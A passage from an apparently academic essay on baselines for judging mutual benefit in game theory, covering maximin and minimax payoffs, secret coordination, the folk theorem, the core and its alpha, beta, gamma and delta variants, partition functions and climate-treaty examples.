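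Buchanan concluded that a person who lives better by raiding than she would by her own work will not agree merely to respect property. The richer party may have to hand over some goods first, much as A pays B. If the two are very unequal in strength, the agreement may even be a form of slavery, in which the weaker party works for the stronger in return for keeping more than she could in a state of conflict. Buchanan included this case to keep his theory general. Slavery counts as mutually beneficial under a baseline that includes threats, because the slave's alternative is worse.

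Gauthier rejected both Buchanan's starting point and that of the economist John Harsanyi, who used the threat point, the payoffs that result if each side carries out its threat. He objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that cooperation that violates the proviso tends to be unstable because it rests on things like ideology, historical accident and unequal technology. Buchanan could reply that an agreement is also unstable if it gives the strong less than they could take. Buchanan also accepted that each party gains by breaking an agreement if the other keeps it, and that large groups therefore need someone to enforce it.

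Both of them may be right about stability, since a deal can fail because it ignores people's power or because that power changes. Suppose A could fireproof her barn at a cost of 2. She could then guarantee herself −2, and paying B 5 would no longer benefit her by the maximin test, even though the terms of the deal would be the same. A realist would say this is the right result, because A no longer has a reason to pay. But the barn was hers before she fireproofed it, and someone who asks whether B has ever done anything for her will want a baseline that doesn't depend on the cost of fireproofing.

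## What the other players can force on one: maximin and minimax

How much harm a group can do to one of its members depends partly on whether the others can coordinate without her finding out. The maximin payoff allows for this possibility. It is what a player gets if she commits to a strategy, perhaps a randomised one, and the others then do their worst against it. The minimax payoff reverses the order. The others commit to a plan, she learns what it is, and she replies as well as she can:

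minimax payoff of *i* = min over *s₋ᵢ* of [ max over *sᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) ]

Replying is never worse than going first, so a player's minimax payoff is at least as high as her maximin payoff.

### Why the two are equal with two players

In the Hi-Lo Game without randomising, Row's maximin payoff is 0. If Column goes first, however, Row can match his choice and get at least 1, so her minimax payoff is 1.

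Randomising closes this gap. Row's maximin payoff rises to 2/3. If Column goes first and plays high with probability *q*, Row can get 2*q* from high or 1 − *q* from low, and she picks the larger. Column minimises that larger payoff by setting *q* = 1/3, which again leaves Row with 2/3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player's maximin and minimax payoffs are equal in every two-player game with finitely many strategies if both players may randomise.

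The reason is that in any two-player game Column can average two mixed strategies to make a third. Each of Column's mixed strategies gives a list of the payoffs Row would get from each of her own strategies. Because Column can average, these lists form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. In Hi-Lo the list is (2*q*, 1 − *q*), and as *q* goes from 0 to 1 the lists trace a straight line from (0, 1) to (2, 0). If Column cannot hold Row below some payoff *v*, then no list has all its entries below *v*. Because the set is convex, there must then be weights, one for each of Row's strategies, that make the weighted average of every list at least *v*. Row guarantees herself *v* by using these weights as her probabilities. In Hi-Lo the weights are 1/3 for high and 2/3 for low.

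Two opponents who randomise independently cannot average their plans in this way, so the argument fails with three players.

### Matching pennies with three players

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a three-person version of matching pennies. Player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses W or E. Only player 3's payoffs matter here.

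| Player 3's payoff | Others play (T, L) | Others play (T, R) or (B, L) | Others play (B, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays W** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **She plays E** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, tell a story that fits these numbers. Two lovers want to meet in secret, either on a garden bridge (T for one, L for the other) or at a woodcutter's cottage (B and R). A chaperone can watch the cottage (W) or the bridge (E). If the lovers meet where she is not watching, they gain 1 each and she loses 1.

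If she doesn't randomise, the duenna can lose 1 wherever she watches, so her maximin payoff is −1. If she watches the cottage with probability *p*, she expects to lose *p* when the lovers go to the bridge and 1 − *p* when they go to the cottage. The larger of these losses is smallest at *p* = 1/2, so randomising raises her maximin payoff to −1/2.

To find the minimax payoff, suppose first that the lovers choose independently, one going to the bridge with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*. The duenna knows *x* and *y* but not where either will go on a given evening. She expects to lose *xy* if she watches the cottage and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if she watches the bridge, so she picks the place with the smaller expected loss. The product of two numbers is never more than the square of their average, so if *a* is the average of *x* and *y*, the two losses are at most *a*² and (1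 − *a*)². Either *a* or 1 − *a* is at most 1/2, so her smaller expected loss is at most 1/4. If each lover tosses a fair coin, she expects to lose 1/4 wherever she watches, so her independent minimax payoff is −1/4.

If the lovers can share one coin toss that she does not see, they can go to the bridge together half the time and to the cottage together half the time. Wherever she watches, she expects to lose 1/2. They cannot make her lose more, because she can guarantee −1/2 by tossing her own coin to choose where to watch. Her minimax payoff against secretly coordinated opponents, called the correlated minimax payoff, therefore equals her maximin payoff. The two are equal in general because opponents who share a secret coin act as a single player, so von Neumann's theorem applies.

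The duenna does better against independent lovers because their separate coins send them to different places half the time. The lovers can produce the payoff list (−1, 0) by both going to the bridge and (0, −1) by both going to the cottage, but they cannot produce the midpoint, (−1/2, −1/2), without a shared coin.

The difference grows with the number of opponents. If ten people all had to be in the same place to make the duenna lose, independent coins would hold her to −1/1,024 and a shared coin to −1/2. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) prove a limit on this difference in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*. If we measure the damage to a player down from her highest payoff in the game, *k* opponents with two options each can do at least 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ as much damage independently as they could together. For two opponents this fraction is one half, which is the ratio in the story of the duenna.

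### A deal worth −0.4

Suppose the lovers agree always to use the bridge, and the duenna agrees to watch it six evenings out of ten. She then expects −0.4. Whether she has gained depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the duenna | Payoff | Result of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, no randomising | −1 | gains 0.6 |
| Maximin with randomising, or correlated minimax | −1/2 | gains 0.1 |
| Independent minimax | −1/4 | loses 0.15 |

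There is a case for each of the last two baselines. The duenna cannot secure −1/4 by her own choice. If she tosses a coin every evening and the lovers always go to the bridge, she gets −1/2, even though they are not coordinating in secret. She does better only if she knows how often each of them goes to each place. But a baseline of −1/2 makes her seem to gain from a deal that is worse for her than ordinary play against two people who cannot communicate. If the lovers acquired a secret telephone, her maximin payoff would stay the same, but her minimax payoff would fall from −1/4 to −1/2, and the same deal would change from a loss to a gain when measured against minimax.

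The deal is also a mutually beneficial practice by Sugden's definition, if the players may randomise. Each lover gets 0.4 but can guarantee only 0, since the other may not turn up. Each of the three could also make someone else worse off, so the participation condition holds. This result is odd because the lovers gain meetings only at the duenna's expense. It arises because each lover's baseline is calculated as if the other might not cooperate, while the duenna's is calculated as if the lovers coordinate perfectly. If the couple counted as one player, no deal could leave both sides above their maximin payoffs.

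In the Snowdrift Game, a driver's maximin and minimax payoffs are all 0, because the worst the others can do to her is to wait, whatever she does. It therefore doesn't matter who commits first or whether the others coordinate. The baselines also coincide in the racket, because burning the barn is the worst B can do to A whether or not A pays. They differ only when the others' best way to hurt a player depends on what she does, so that they have to guess.

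### The folk theorem

Minimax payoffs are the standard baseline in the theory of repeated games, where the same people play the same game many times. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) call an outcome individually rational if it gives every player more than her minimax payoff. The folk theorem, the main result in the theory, holds that any such outcome can result from a Nash equilibrium if the game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about the future. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold her to her minimax payoff from then on.

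Suppose the three drivers get stuck every day, and each driver values a payoff tomorrow at *δ* times the same payoff today. If all three dig every day, each gets 2 a day. A driver who stops digging gets 4 once, and then 0 every day because the others also stop. Digging every day is worth 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 4 if *δ* is more than 1/2, so in that case she does better to keep digging.

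The arrangement in which A and B dig while C waits can also last. A and B get 1 a day, and either could get 4 once by stopping, so they keep digging if *δ* is more than 3/4. C has no reason to change. Like Sugden's gain condition, the folk theorem's condition allows C to free ride, because it was designed to show which arrangements can last, whether or not everyone contributes.

The threat is believable in the snowdrift because a driver does best to wait when the others wait. In other games, punishing someone hurts the punishers, who may prefer to forgive. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by limiting how long the punishment lasts and, with three or more players, rewarding those who carry it out. Their result for three or more players requires the game to have enough different combinations of payoffs to make these rewards possible.

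In a footnote, Fudenberg and Maskin observe that with three or more players, the others might push a player below her minimax payoff by coordinating through a random device that she cannot see. They rule this out, as the rest of the literature does. Bavly and Peretz explain why this is reasonable when everyone sees all past moves. The lovers' past choices may have been related, but the duenna has seen them too, and given what all three know, the lovers choose their next moves independently. She therefore gets at least −1/4 on average in any equilibrium, so the deal worth −0.4 cannot last, because she would do better to break it and accept the punishment.

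### When the others can coordinate in secret

The argument fails if the others observe something that the punished player does not. In one of Gossner and Hörner's examples, everybody learns each evening whether the lovers went to the same place, but the duenna doesn't learn which place. Each lover knows their own choice, so if they matched, both know the location and she does not, and they can return there the next evening. In Gossner and Hörner's scheme, the lovers toss separate coins on odd evenings and use what they have learned on even ones. Their chance of meeting is 1/4 on odd evenings and 3/8 on even ones.

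In another example, the duenna sees every move the lovers make, but this doesn't protect her. Each evening both lovers receive the same report of where she was. The report is random and tells them nothing about her, but they use it as a shared coin flip and meet half the time.

Gossner and Hörner prove that the others cannot hold a player below her independent minimax payoff if, given everything she has seen, their observations are always independent of one another. The same holds if she could bring this about by deliberately scrambling part of her information. For games played once, after each player has received a private signal, they also prove the converse. If the signals fail this condition, there is some game in which the others can use them to push her lower. For repeated games, they prove only that the condition is sufficient.

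Nearly independent observations can still be dangerous, since small amounts of shared information add up. Suppose both lovers see the same rare sign on one evening in a thousand, and the duenna never learns anything. A single evening's sign is almost useless for making a joint random choice. After many years, however, they can count how often they have seen it, and whether the count is above or below its expected value is close to an even bet. They can use the result to choose between going to the bridge for ever and going to the cottage for ever, and she has to guess which. Gossner and Hörner show that near-independence is enough to protect a player who can tell from her own observations what the others have been doing. A duenna who could do this would soon notice that the lovers always went to the same place.

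If each player remembers only a certain number of past rounds, the lovers can also coordinate by following a long sequence of matching choices that looks random to anyone whose memory is shorter than the sequence. Bavly and Peretz prove that how much the others can coordinate is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to hers. If she remembers far more than they do, she gets close to −1/4 or better. Peretz had shown in 2013 that a memory only a fixed number of times longer than theirs is not always enough.

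The others can coordinate even against a player who sees and remembers all their moves. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) assumes that the players have limited computing power and that secure encryption exists. When one player breaks the agreement, the others use their moves in the game to send each other an encrypted random number. She sees these moves but cannot decipher them. The others then use the number to generate what looks to her like a shared series of coin tosses, and so hold her to the correlated minimax payoff. Olivier Gossner had earlier obtained similar results for three players who do not discount the future.

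Most people who want to gang up on a third person have easier methods, such as talking in private. A player can seldom be sure that the others have no secret channel, which favours a baseline of −1/2 for everyday dealings.

### Handing the decision to an intermediary

Players can also coordinate through an intermediary that acts for all of them, such as a cartel organiser, an online platform or an AI agent. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask what players would accept from an intermediary that chooses a strategy profile for them, possibly by lottery, when each player may refuse to delegate and choose for herself. The answer depends on what the intermediary can do to a player who refuses.

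If a player leaves a weak intermediary, it keeps choosing for the others as it would have done, so it cannot punish her. She only loses the benefit of having her choice coordinated with theirs. A lottery over strategy profiles that nobody would leave on these terms is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one, and many games have others. In the Snowdrift Game, a driver who leaves gets more by waiting whatever the intermediary has told the rest to do, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the outcome in which everyone waits, and a weak intermediary can sustain nothing else.

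A strong intermediary turns all the others against a player who leaves. It can sustain any lottery that gives each player, on average, at least her maximin payoff with randomising. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg call these lotteries individually rational correlated profiles, and they include every coarse correlated equilibrium. In the Snowdrift Game they include any lottery that gives each driver at least 0 on average. For example, all three may dig, A and B may dig while C waits, or the intermediary may draw lots and send one driver to dig alone. Drawing lots gives each driver an average of (−2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2, the same as if they all dug. The intermediary cannot make A dig alone every time, because A would get −2 and could get 0 by leaving.

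The strong intermediary's limit matches Sugden's gain condition, except that it also permits a player to get exactly her maximin payoff. It differs from the folk theorem's limit, as Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg point out, because an intermediary can coordinate the punishers. The intermediary could therefore hold the duenna to the deal worth −0.4.

In her case even a weak intermediary could do this. Suppose it tosses a coin to send both lovers to the bridge or both to the cottage, and sends the duenna to the right place six times out of ten. If she leaves, the lovers still go to the same place and she still cannot tell which, so she expects −0.5. A lover who leaves and always goes to the bridge meets the other unwatched one evening in five, compared with two in five by staying. The weak intermediary does not need to punish the duenna, because it already helps the lovers coordinate against her.

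In some games even a strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome. In an example from the paper, two drivers park on a circular road, and each may pay the fee or dodge it. An inspector starts at a random point, goes round the road, and fines only the first dodger she finds. Suppose parking is worth 10, the fee is 2 and the fine is 5. Each driver can guarantee 8 by paying. If only one dodges, that driver pays 5 instead of 2, and if both dodge, they pay 5 in total instead of 4. Any outcome except (pay, pay) therefore lowers their total and leaves at least one of them with less than 8. A driver may still be tempted to dodge if the other does. With three parking places, a driver who parks just beyond another dodger on the inspector's route is caught only a third of the time, and expects 8.33.

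Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome in exactly those games where two conditions hold. Each player can secure her payoff at that outcome by doing her own part, and every other outcome has a lower total payoff once each player's payoffs are suitably rescaled. In such a game, no outcome gives everybody more than they can guarantee themselves, so there is no mutually beneficial practice. A regulator trying to prevent collusion would want the game to meet these conditions.

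### Working out the numbers

A maximin payoff is much easier to compute than an independent minimax payoff. To find her maximin payoff, a player chooses the probabilities of her strategies to maximize a number *v*, such that she expects at least *v* against every combination of the others' strategies. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. With three players who have 100 strategies each, it has 100 unknown probabilities and 10,000 combinations to check.

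The independent minimax payoff is harder to compute because the others' probabilities multiply each other, as in the duenna's loss *xy*. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008) show in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* that it can be irrational even in very small games with whole-number payoffs. This happens if the duenna loses 2 instead of 1 when the lovers meet at the cottage. The lovers then hold her to −(6 − 4√2), about −0.343, by each going to the bridge with probability 2 − √2. Her maximin payoff in the same game is −2/3.

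In larger games, even approximating a player's minimax payoff is hard. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves this using the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that no two linked points match. The proof turns any network with *n* points into a three-player game. Two players each name a point and a colour. The third player wins 1 if the colours they name are inconsistent with a valid colouring, or if she correctly guesses the point that one of them named. If the network has a valid colouring, the first two players can each pick a point at random and give its colour, which holds her to 1/*n* on average. If it has none, they sometimes contradict each other, and she can get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²) on average. A fast way to approximate her minimax payoff closely enough to tell these two cases apart would therefore also be a fast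 way to solve the colouring problem. That problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

Accepting an approximate answer makes the problem only somewhat easier. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Hansen and colleagues give a method that works for any fixed margin of error, but its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the game. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012) argue in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant…* that no fast method can guarantee a margin of error smaller than about 0.19, assuming that it is hard to find a densely connected group hidden in a random network. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding exactly whether a three-player minimax payoff is at most 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and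 inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

The difficulty of computing a player's independent minimax payoff depends on how many strategies she has. If she has only a few, Hansen and colleagues' method is fast even when the others have many. A player with many strategies may be unable to work out whether a deal beats her independent minimax payoff, although she can always check it against her maximin payoff.

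Finding an equilibrium, a separate task from finding the worst the others can do, also becomes harder with teams. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, study two teams with exactly opposed interests whose members choose independently. A linear program finds a Nash equilibrium when each team has one player, but with two players per team, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as in general games.

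These results also affect the folk theorem, because players who rely on it must know how to punish. Borgs and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is intractable in general. Halpern and colleagues avoid this obstacle with the same encryption that lets the punishers coordinate. A coordinated punishment, unlike an independent one, can be found with a linear program.

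## What a subgroup could secure for itself: coalitions and the core

Players who can coordinate against one person can also coordinate for their own benefit. In game theory, a coalition is any set of players who choose their strategies together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each coalition a number, its worth, which is the highest total payoff its members can guarantee whatever everyone else does. The full list of these numbers is the game's characteristic function. With *S* for a coalition,

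*w*(*S*) = max over joint plans of *S* of [ min over plans of the others of the total payoff of *S* ]

For a coalition of one, this is the maximin payoff.

In the Snowdrift Game, a single driver is worth 0. When A and B act together and C waits, they get −2 and 4 if one of them digs, or 1 each if both dig, for a total of 2 either way. C can only raise that total by digging, so the pair is worth 2. All three drivers together are worth 6, because the benefits total 12 and the cost is 6 however many of them dig.

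### The core

An outcome is in the core if no coalition can improve on it for all its members by acting on its own. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the idea. If players can pay one another, an outcome is in the core when the payoffs add up to the worth of the whole group and every smaller coalition gets at least its own worth.

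For the three drivers, an outcome is in the core exactly when the payoffs add up to 6, each driver gets at least 0, and each pair gets at least 2. The pair condition leaves the third driver with at most 4, so the core contains every division of the 6 that gives each driver between 0 and 4. It includes the equal outcome (2, 2, 2) and also (1, 1, 4), where A and B dig while C waits. Although C gets a free ride, A and B can't guarantee themselves more than the 2 they already have by acting together.

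The core can be empty. Suppose three people divide 12 by majority vote. Any two of them can outvote the third and take everything, so each pair is worth 12. Whatever the division, some pair has less than 12 and can do better. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a general test in the 1960s. In this test, each player divides her time among several coalitions, and each coalition earns a fraction of its worth equal to the fraction of time its members all give it. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than the whole group earns by working together full time. In the majority vote, three pairs each working half the time would earn 18, more than 12. In the Snowdrift Game they would earn 3, less than 6.

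Adding the members' payoffs makes sense only if they can pay each other in something they all value equally. Aumann and Peleg (1960) dropped this assumption in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. They assigned each coalition the set of all payoff combinations it can secure for its members, instead of a single number. The drivers' core is the same either way. A and B can secure 1 each by both digging, or any other split of 2 between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) by using a lottery to decide who digs, but they cannot both secure more than 1.

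### Why Sugden holds a subgroup's behaviour fixed

The core allows C's free ride because it requires only that A and B get at least as much as they could secure together without C. A stricter condition would require that no subgroup smaller than the whole can secure for all its members what they currently get. The outcome (1, 1, 4) would fail this condition, because A and B can secure 1 each by digging.

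This stricter requirement implies Sugden's participation condition. If a subgroup fails the participation condition, its members could keep to their parts and lose nothing, whatever the others did, so they can secure their current payoffs. But the participation condition considers only what happens when the subgroup's members keep to their parts, so a subgroup can pass it and still be able to secure its current payoffs, or better ones, by changing its behaviour.

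Sugden explains this choice with an example. A million people use a road network and all follow a priority rule that works well. Traffic engineers then show that another rule would be slightly better for everyone. If 999,999 drivers switched to it, each of them might be sure of being better off, whatever the last driver did. Sugden thinks it is still right to say that the 999,999 benefit from the last driver's compliance with the existing rule, and that the rule is mutually beneficial. He wants the definition to include practices that are less than ideal. Exempting only the whole group from the stricter requirement would not achieve this, since 999,999 drivers can do almost anything that a million can.

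A critic can reply that a practice may meet both conditions and still exploit a group that could do better by itself. Suppose that A and B work in C's field for a wage of 1 each, which leaves C with 8. A and B could instead clear a plot of common land together, which would be worth 3 to each of them, but neither could clear it alone. Each person's maximin payoff is 0, so the gain condition holds. The participation condition holds too, because C could withhold the wages, leaving A and B with nothing for their work, and either worker could stop working. Working for C is therefore mutually beneficial under the definition, although A and B get only 2 between them and could secure 6. The participation condition counts the wages as a benefit from C because it compares them with unpaid work in C's field, which A and B have no reason to do.

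The critic is right about the field but not about the road. The last driver would be better off if everybody changed rules, whereas C would lose 8 if A and B left. A definition could use this difference by excluding a practice only if some subgroup could do better by itself and doing so would leave the rest worse off, even after they adapted as well as they could. This would allow the old priority rule and exclude the work in C's field. It would not exclude the free rider in the snowdrift, since A and B have nothing better to switch to, so the participation condition would still be needed.

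### Fixed in advance or in reply

A coalition's guarantee can depend on who commits first, as a single player's can. Aumann distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A coalition is alpha-effective for a set of payoffs if it has one joint plan, possibly randomised, that gives its members at least those payoffs whatever the others do. It is beta-effective if, for every plan the others might adopt, it has some reply that gives its members at least those payoffs. The corresponding cores are called the alpha core and the beta core.

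In Aumann's example, A and B jointly choose between top and bottom, and C chooses between left and right. The table gives A's and B's payoffs.

| | C plays left | C plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B play top** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A and B play bottom** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If A and B know what C will do, they can always get 0 each by playing bottom against left and top against right. If they must choose first, B loses 1 if they play top and C plays left, and A loses 1 if they play bottom and C plays right. Randomising does not help, because it cannot rule out both losses. The pair is therefore beta-effective for (0, 0) but not alpha-effective.

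The example depends on A and B being unable to transfer payoffs to each other. Their payoffs add up to 0 in every cell, so with transfers whoever gained could compensate the other. When the members of a coalition can share their total, they have a single payoff to protect, and von Neumann's theorem makes the two guarantees equal if the members of each side can randomise jointly. The guarantees are also equal in the Snowdrift Game, because the worst C can do to A and B is to wait, whatever A and B do.

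Aumann argued that the beta core is the appropriate one for repeated games. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. If a game is repeated forever and players care about their average payoff, the payoffs of its strong equilibria are exactly the beta core of the game played once. This is a version of the folk theorem for groups. For the drivers, it means that an arrangement in which A and B dig every day while C waits can last even if any two of them can coordinate. A and B could stop digging, but if C keeps waiting, they cannot both get more than 1 a day.

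### Would the others really do their worst?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the worst case mainly to study zero-sum games, where the others gain whatever a coalition loses and so minimize its payoff by maximizing their own. In the survey *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) say that assuming the worst case is also harmless in exchange economies without side effects on third parties. In other games, the others may have to lower their own payoffs to lower the coalition's.

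Ray and Vohra's earlier paper, *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1999), gives an example in which three firms sell the same product and may form a cartel. Suppose, for illustration, that the cartel earns 36 in total, two competing sellers earn 16 each, and three earn 9 each. If one firm leaves the cartel, the other two could hold its earnings to 0 by flooding the market. Under the alpha convention, a firm in the cartel should therefore accept any share above 0. Ray and Vohra call this "clearly absurd", since flooding the market would ruin the other two as well.

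*Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) gives two milder conventions, in which each player names the coalition she wants to join. In the gamma model, a coalition forms only if everyone in it names it, so if one member leaves, the rest split up into single players. In the delta model, players who name the same coalition stay together even if others they named do not join them. *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) gives an example with eight players in the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. If players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair, then 1, 2, 5 and 6 end up alone under gamma, while under delta {1, 2} and {5, 6} stay together as pairs. Players 7 and 8 stay together in both cases.

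Hart and Kurz studied which groupings of players would last. Applying their conventions to the core also requires an assumption about how the groups behave once they have formed. For the gamma core, Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, assumes that the coalition that leaves maximises its total payoff while each remaining player maximises its own. Any harm the remaining players do to the coalition is incidental.

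The table shows what one firm or one driver can expect after leaving an agreement among all three.

| What the other two do | Convention | A firm (equal share in the cartel: 12) | A driver (equal share if all dig: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their worst | Alpha and beta | 0 | 0 |
| Each looks after itself | Gamma | 9 | 0 |
| Stay together | Delta | 16 | 4 |

The gamma core of the Snowdrift Game is the same as the alpha core. A driver who leaves gets 0, because the other two each prefer to wait. Two drivers who leave together still get 2 in total, because the third waits. The free-riding outcome (1, 1, 4) is therefore also in the gamma core.

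Under the delta convention, the two drivers left behind still prefer sharing 2 to getting nothing, so at least one of them digs and the driver who left gets 4. Any of the three could leave, so an agreement would have to give each of them at least 4. That comes to 12, but only 6 is available, so the core is empty. The cartel's core is also empty, because its three members would each claim 16, for a total of 48, and the cartel earns only 36.

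### Whether the walk-away payoff of 4 is credible

The delta convention is right about the drivers only if the two who are left would keep digging. Ray and Vohra ask whether the firms left in a cartel would likewise keep cooperating. After one firm leaves, the other two earn 16 between them, so at least one of them gets no more than 8 and could get 9 by leaving too. All three firms then compete and earn 9 each, which is less than their equal share of 12 in the cartel, so a firm that thinks ahead stays.

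The drivers, by contrast, would stay together if C left for good, because A and B get 1 each by digging together and 0 if they split up. C can therefore count on 4. Ray and Vohra's second example, about three people who provide a public good, is nearly the same game. Each gets 1 if all cooperate, a person who leaves gets 2, the remaining two get 0.25 each, and all get 0 if nobody cooperates. Halving the payoffs of the Snowdrift Game gives the same numbers, except that the remaining two get 0.5. Ray and Vohra find it difficult to see how the three could avoid an inefficient outcome. In the Snowdrift Game the total is still 6 when C leaves, but A and B bear the whole cost.

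*The Core of a Partition Function Game* builds this kind of reasoning into the definition of the core. When a coalition leaves, the remaining players face a smaller game, and the coalition expects them to reach an outcome in that game's core. Under this definition, the cartel can survive, but the drivers have no stable agreement.

Chander disagrees about cases like the drivers'. He thinks the two left behind may refuse to cooperate without the third, because refusing can bring her back. In his model, each round starts with everyone separate, and each player announces whether she will cooperate. Those who say yes then decide together whether to go ahead or dissolve their coalition. If no coalition forms, there is another round. Suppose C refuses. A and B can dig now for 1 each, or dissolve their coalition and get 2 each in the next round, when C joins. If they dissolve it, C gains nothing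 by refusing, so she might as well join at once. Chander concludes that all three cooperate whenever the gamma core is not empty and the players share their gains according to it.

His model assumes that a delayed payoff is worth as much as an immediate one. If a payoff one round later is worth only *δ* times as much, A and B do better to wait only if 2*δ* is more than 1 and they expect C to give in. If they believe that she will refuse in every round, their best choice is to dig now, and she gets 4 by refusing. Both patterns of behaviour are self-enforcing, so Chander's argument shows that full cooperation is possible but not that it is the only possible result.

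Commitment matters for the same reason in economist Eric Maskin's model, which Chander discusses. Three people can earn 24 together. A pair earns 12 if it is A and B, 13 if it is A and C, and 14 if it is B and C. Someone left outside a pair gets 9, and everyone gets 0 if no two cooperate. The players arrive one at a time, and A makes an irreversible decision not to join B. A and B then compete for C. A gets 9 if B wins C, so A will pay C at most 4, which is 13 − 9. B pays C 4 and keeps 10, while A gets 9. If A had joined B, A would have kept only 5 after leaving 10 for B and 9 for C. A therefore prefers to stay out, although the three together then earn 23 instead of 24. If A could still change its mind, C might refuse to join B and wait for A and B to pair up.

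The payoff of 4 measures a driver's temptation to leave, but it is a poor baseline for mutual benefit. Compared with it, every driver loses 2 when all three dig, even though they would all get 0 if they all left. A driver can get 4 only if the other two keep digging, so the three drivers cannot all get 4 at once. No outcome could give everybody more than a baseline of this kind.

### When one number per group is not enough

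The conventions differ because what a coalition can get often depends on how everyone else is organised. A characteristic function leaves this out, since it gives each coalition only one number. In 1963 the mathematicians Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed the partition function, which gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the remaining players might divide into coalitions. Within each division, the members of a coalition act together, and the coalitions compete with one another. According to Ray and Vohra's survey, economists have used partition functions to study customs unions, political conflict and cartels.

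International agreements on pollution are an example. Suppose four identical countries can each cut emissions. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to each of the four, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a further unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains. Each member of a coalition of *k* countries counts the benefit to all members, so it cuts *k* units. Each country's payoff is the total cut by all four minus its own cost.

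| How the countries group themselves | Total cut | Payoff of each country |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 4 | 3.5 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 4 in the pair, 5.5 alone |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 |
| Three together, one alone | 10 | 5.5 in the three, 9.5 alone |
| All four together | 16 | 8 |

A country on its own gets 3.5, 5.5 or 9.5, depending on what the other three do, so no single number can represent its payoff. If the others stopped cutting altogether, it would get only 0.5, its maximin payoff.

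Whether a treaty among all four would last depends on the payoff a country expects after leaving. If the other three go on cooperating, it gets 9.5 instead of 8. If all four countries demanded 9.5 to stay, they would need 38 in total, but the treaty produces only 32. If the treaty lapses and every country acts alone, the one that left gets 3.5, so it does better to stay. Pairs and groups of three also do better to stay in that case, since they would get only 4 and 5.5 per country by leaving. The equal treaty is therefore in the gamma core.

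Tulkens and Chander (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, introduced the gamma core for problems of this kind. They wanted an agreement that no group of countries would gain by leaving, and pointed out that defining one requires specifying how the countries outside the group behave. Much other work on environmental treaties uses a model in which each country first decides whether to join, and the members then choose their cuts together. If one member leaves, the rest adjust their cuts but stay together. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

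With the costs and benefits above, this second approach gives a treaty of three countries. That is true even if there are 100 countries in the world:

| Treaty among 100 countries | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 99.5 |
| Two members | 100 | 101.5 |
| Three members | 101.5 | 105.5 |
| Four members | 104 | 111.5 |

With four members, for example, the total cut is 4 × 4 + 96 = 112, so each member gets 112 − 8 = 104 and each outsider gets 112 − 0.5 = 111.5.

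A member of the three-country treaty gets 101.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. An outsider that joined would drop from 105.5 to 104, so the treaty does not grow. If all 100 countries cooperated, each would get 5,000. That 100-country treaty is stable under the gamma convention but not under the second approach. The two approaches use the same costs and benefits and differ only in what a country expects the others to do after it leaves.

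Sugden's two conditions do not separate these cases either. Even with no treaty, each country gets 99.5, far more than its maximin payoff of 0.5, and any country could make all the others worse off by cutting nothing. The practice of each country cutting 1 unit out of self-interest therefore already counts as mutually beneficial. A treaty of three raises its members' payoffs by only 2, from 99.5 to 101.5, but measured from the maximin baseline, each member's gain from cooperation is 101.

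## What would happen without the deal: equilibrium, default play and outside options

Each member of the three-country treaty gets 101 more than its maximin payoff, but only 2 more than it would have got without a treaty. To find out what a deal changes, it makes sense to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the deal.

### The equilibrium payoff as baseline

Game theorists usually expect self-interested players to end up at a Nash equilibrium, so its payoffs are an obvious estimate of what would have happened without a deal. They are never below the maximin payoffs, because a player who got less than she could guarantee would switch to the strategy that guarantees it. Any outcome that gives everyone more than some equilibrium therefore also meets Sugden's gain condition. The reverse is false. In the Market Game, the sale gives both traders more than they can guarantee,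 but no more than self-interested play would give them.

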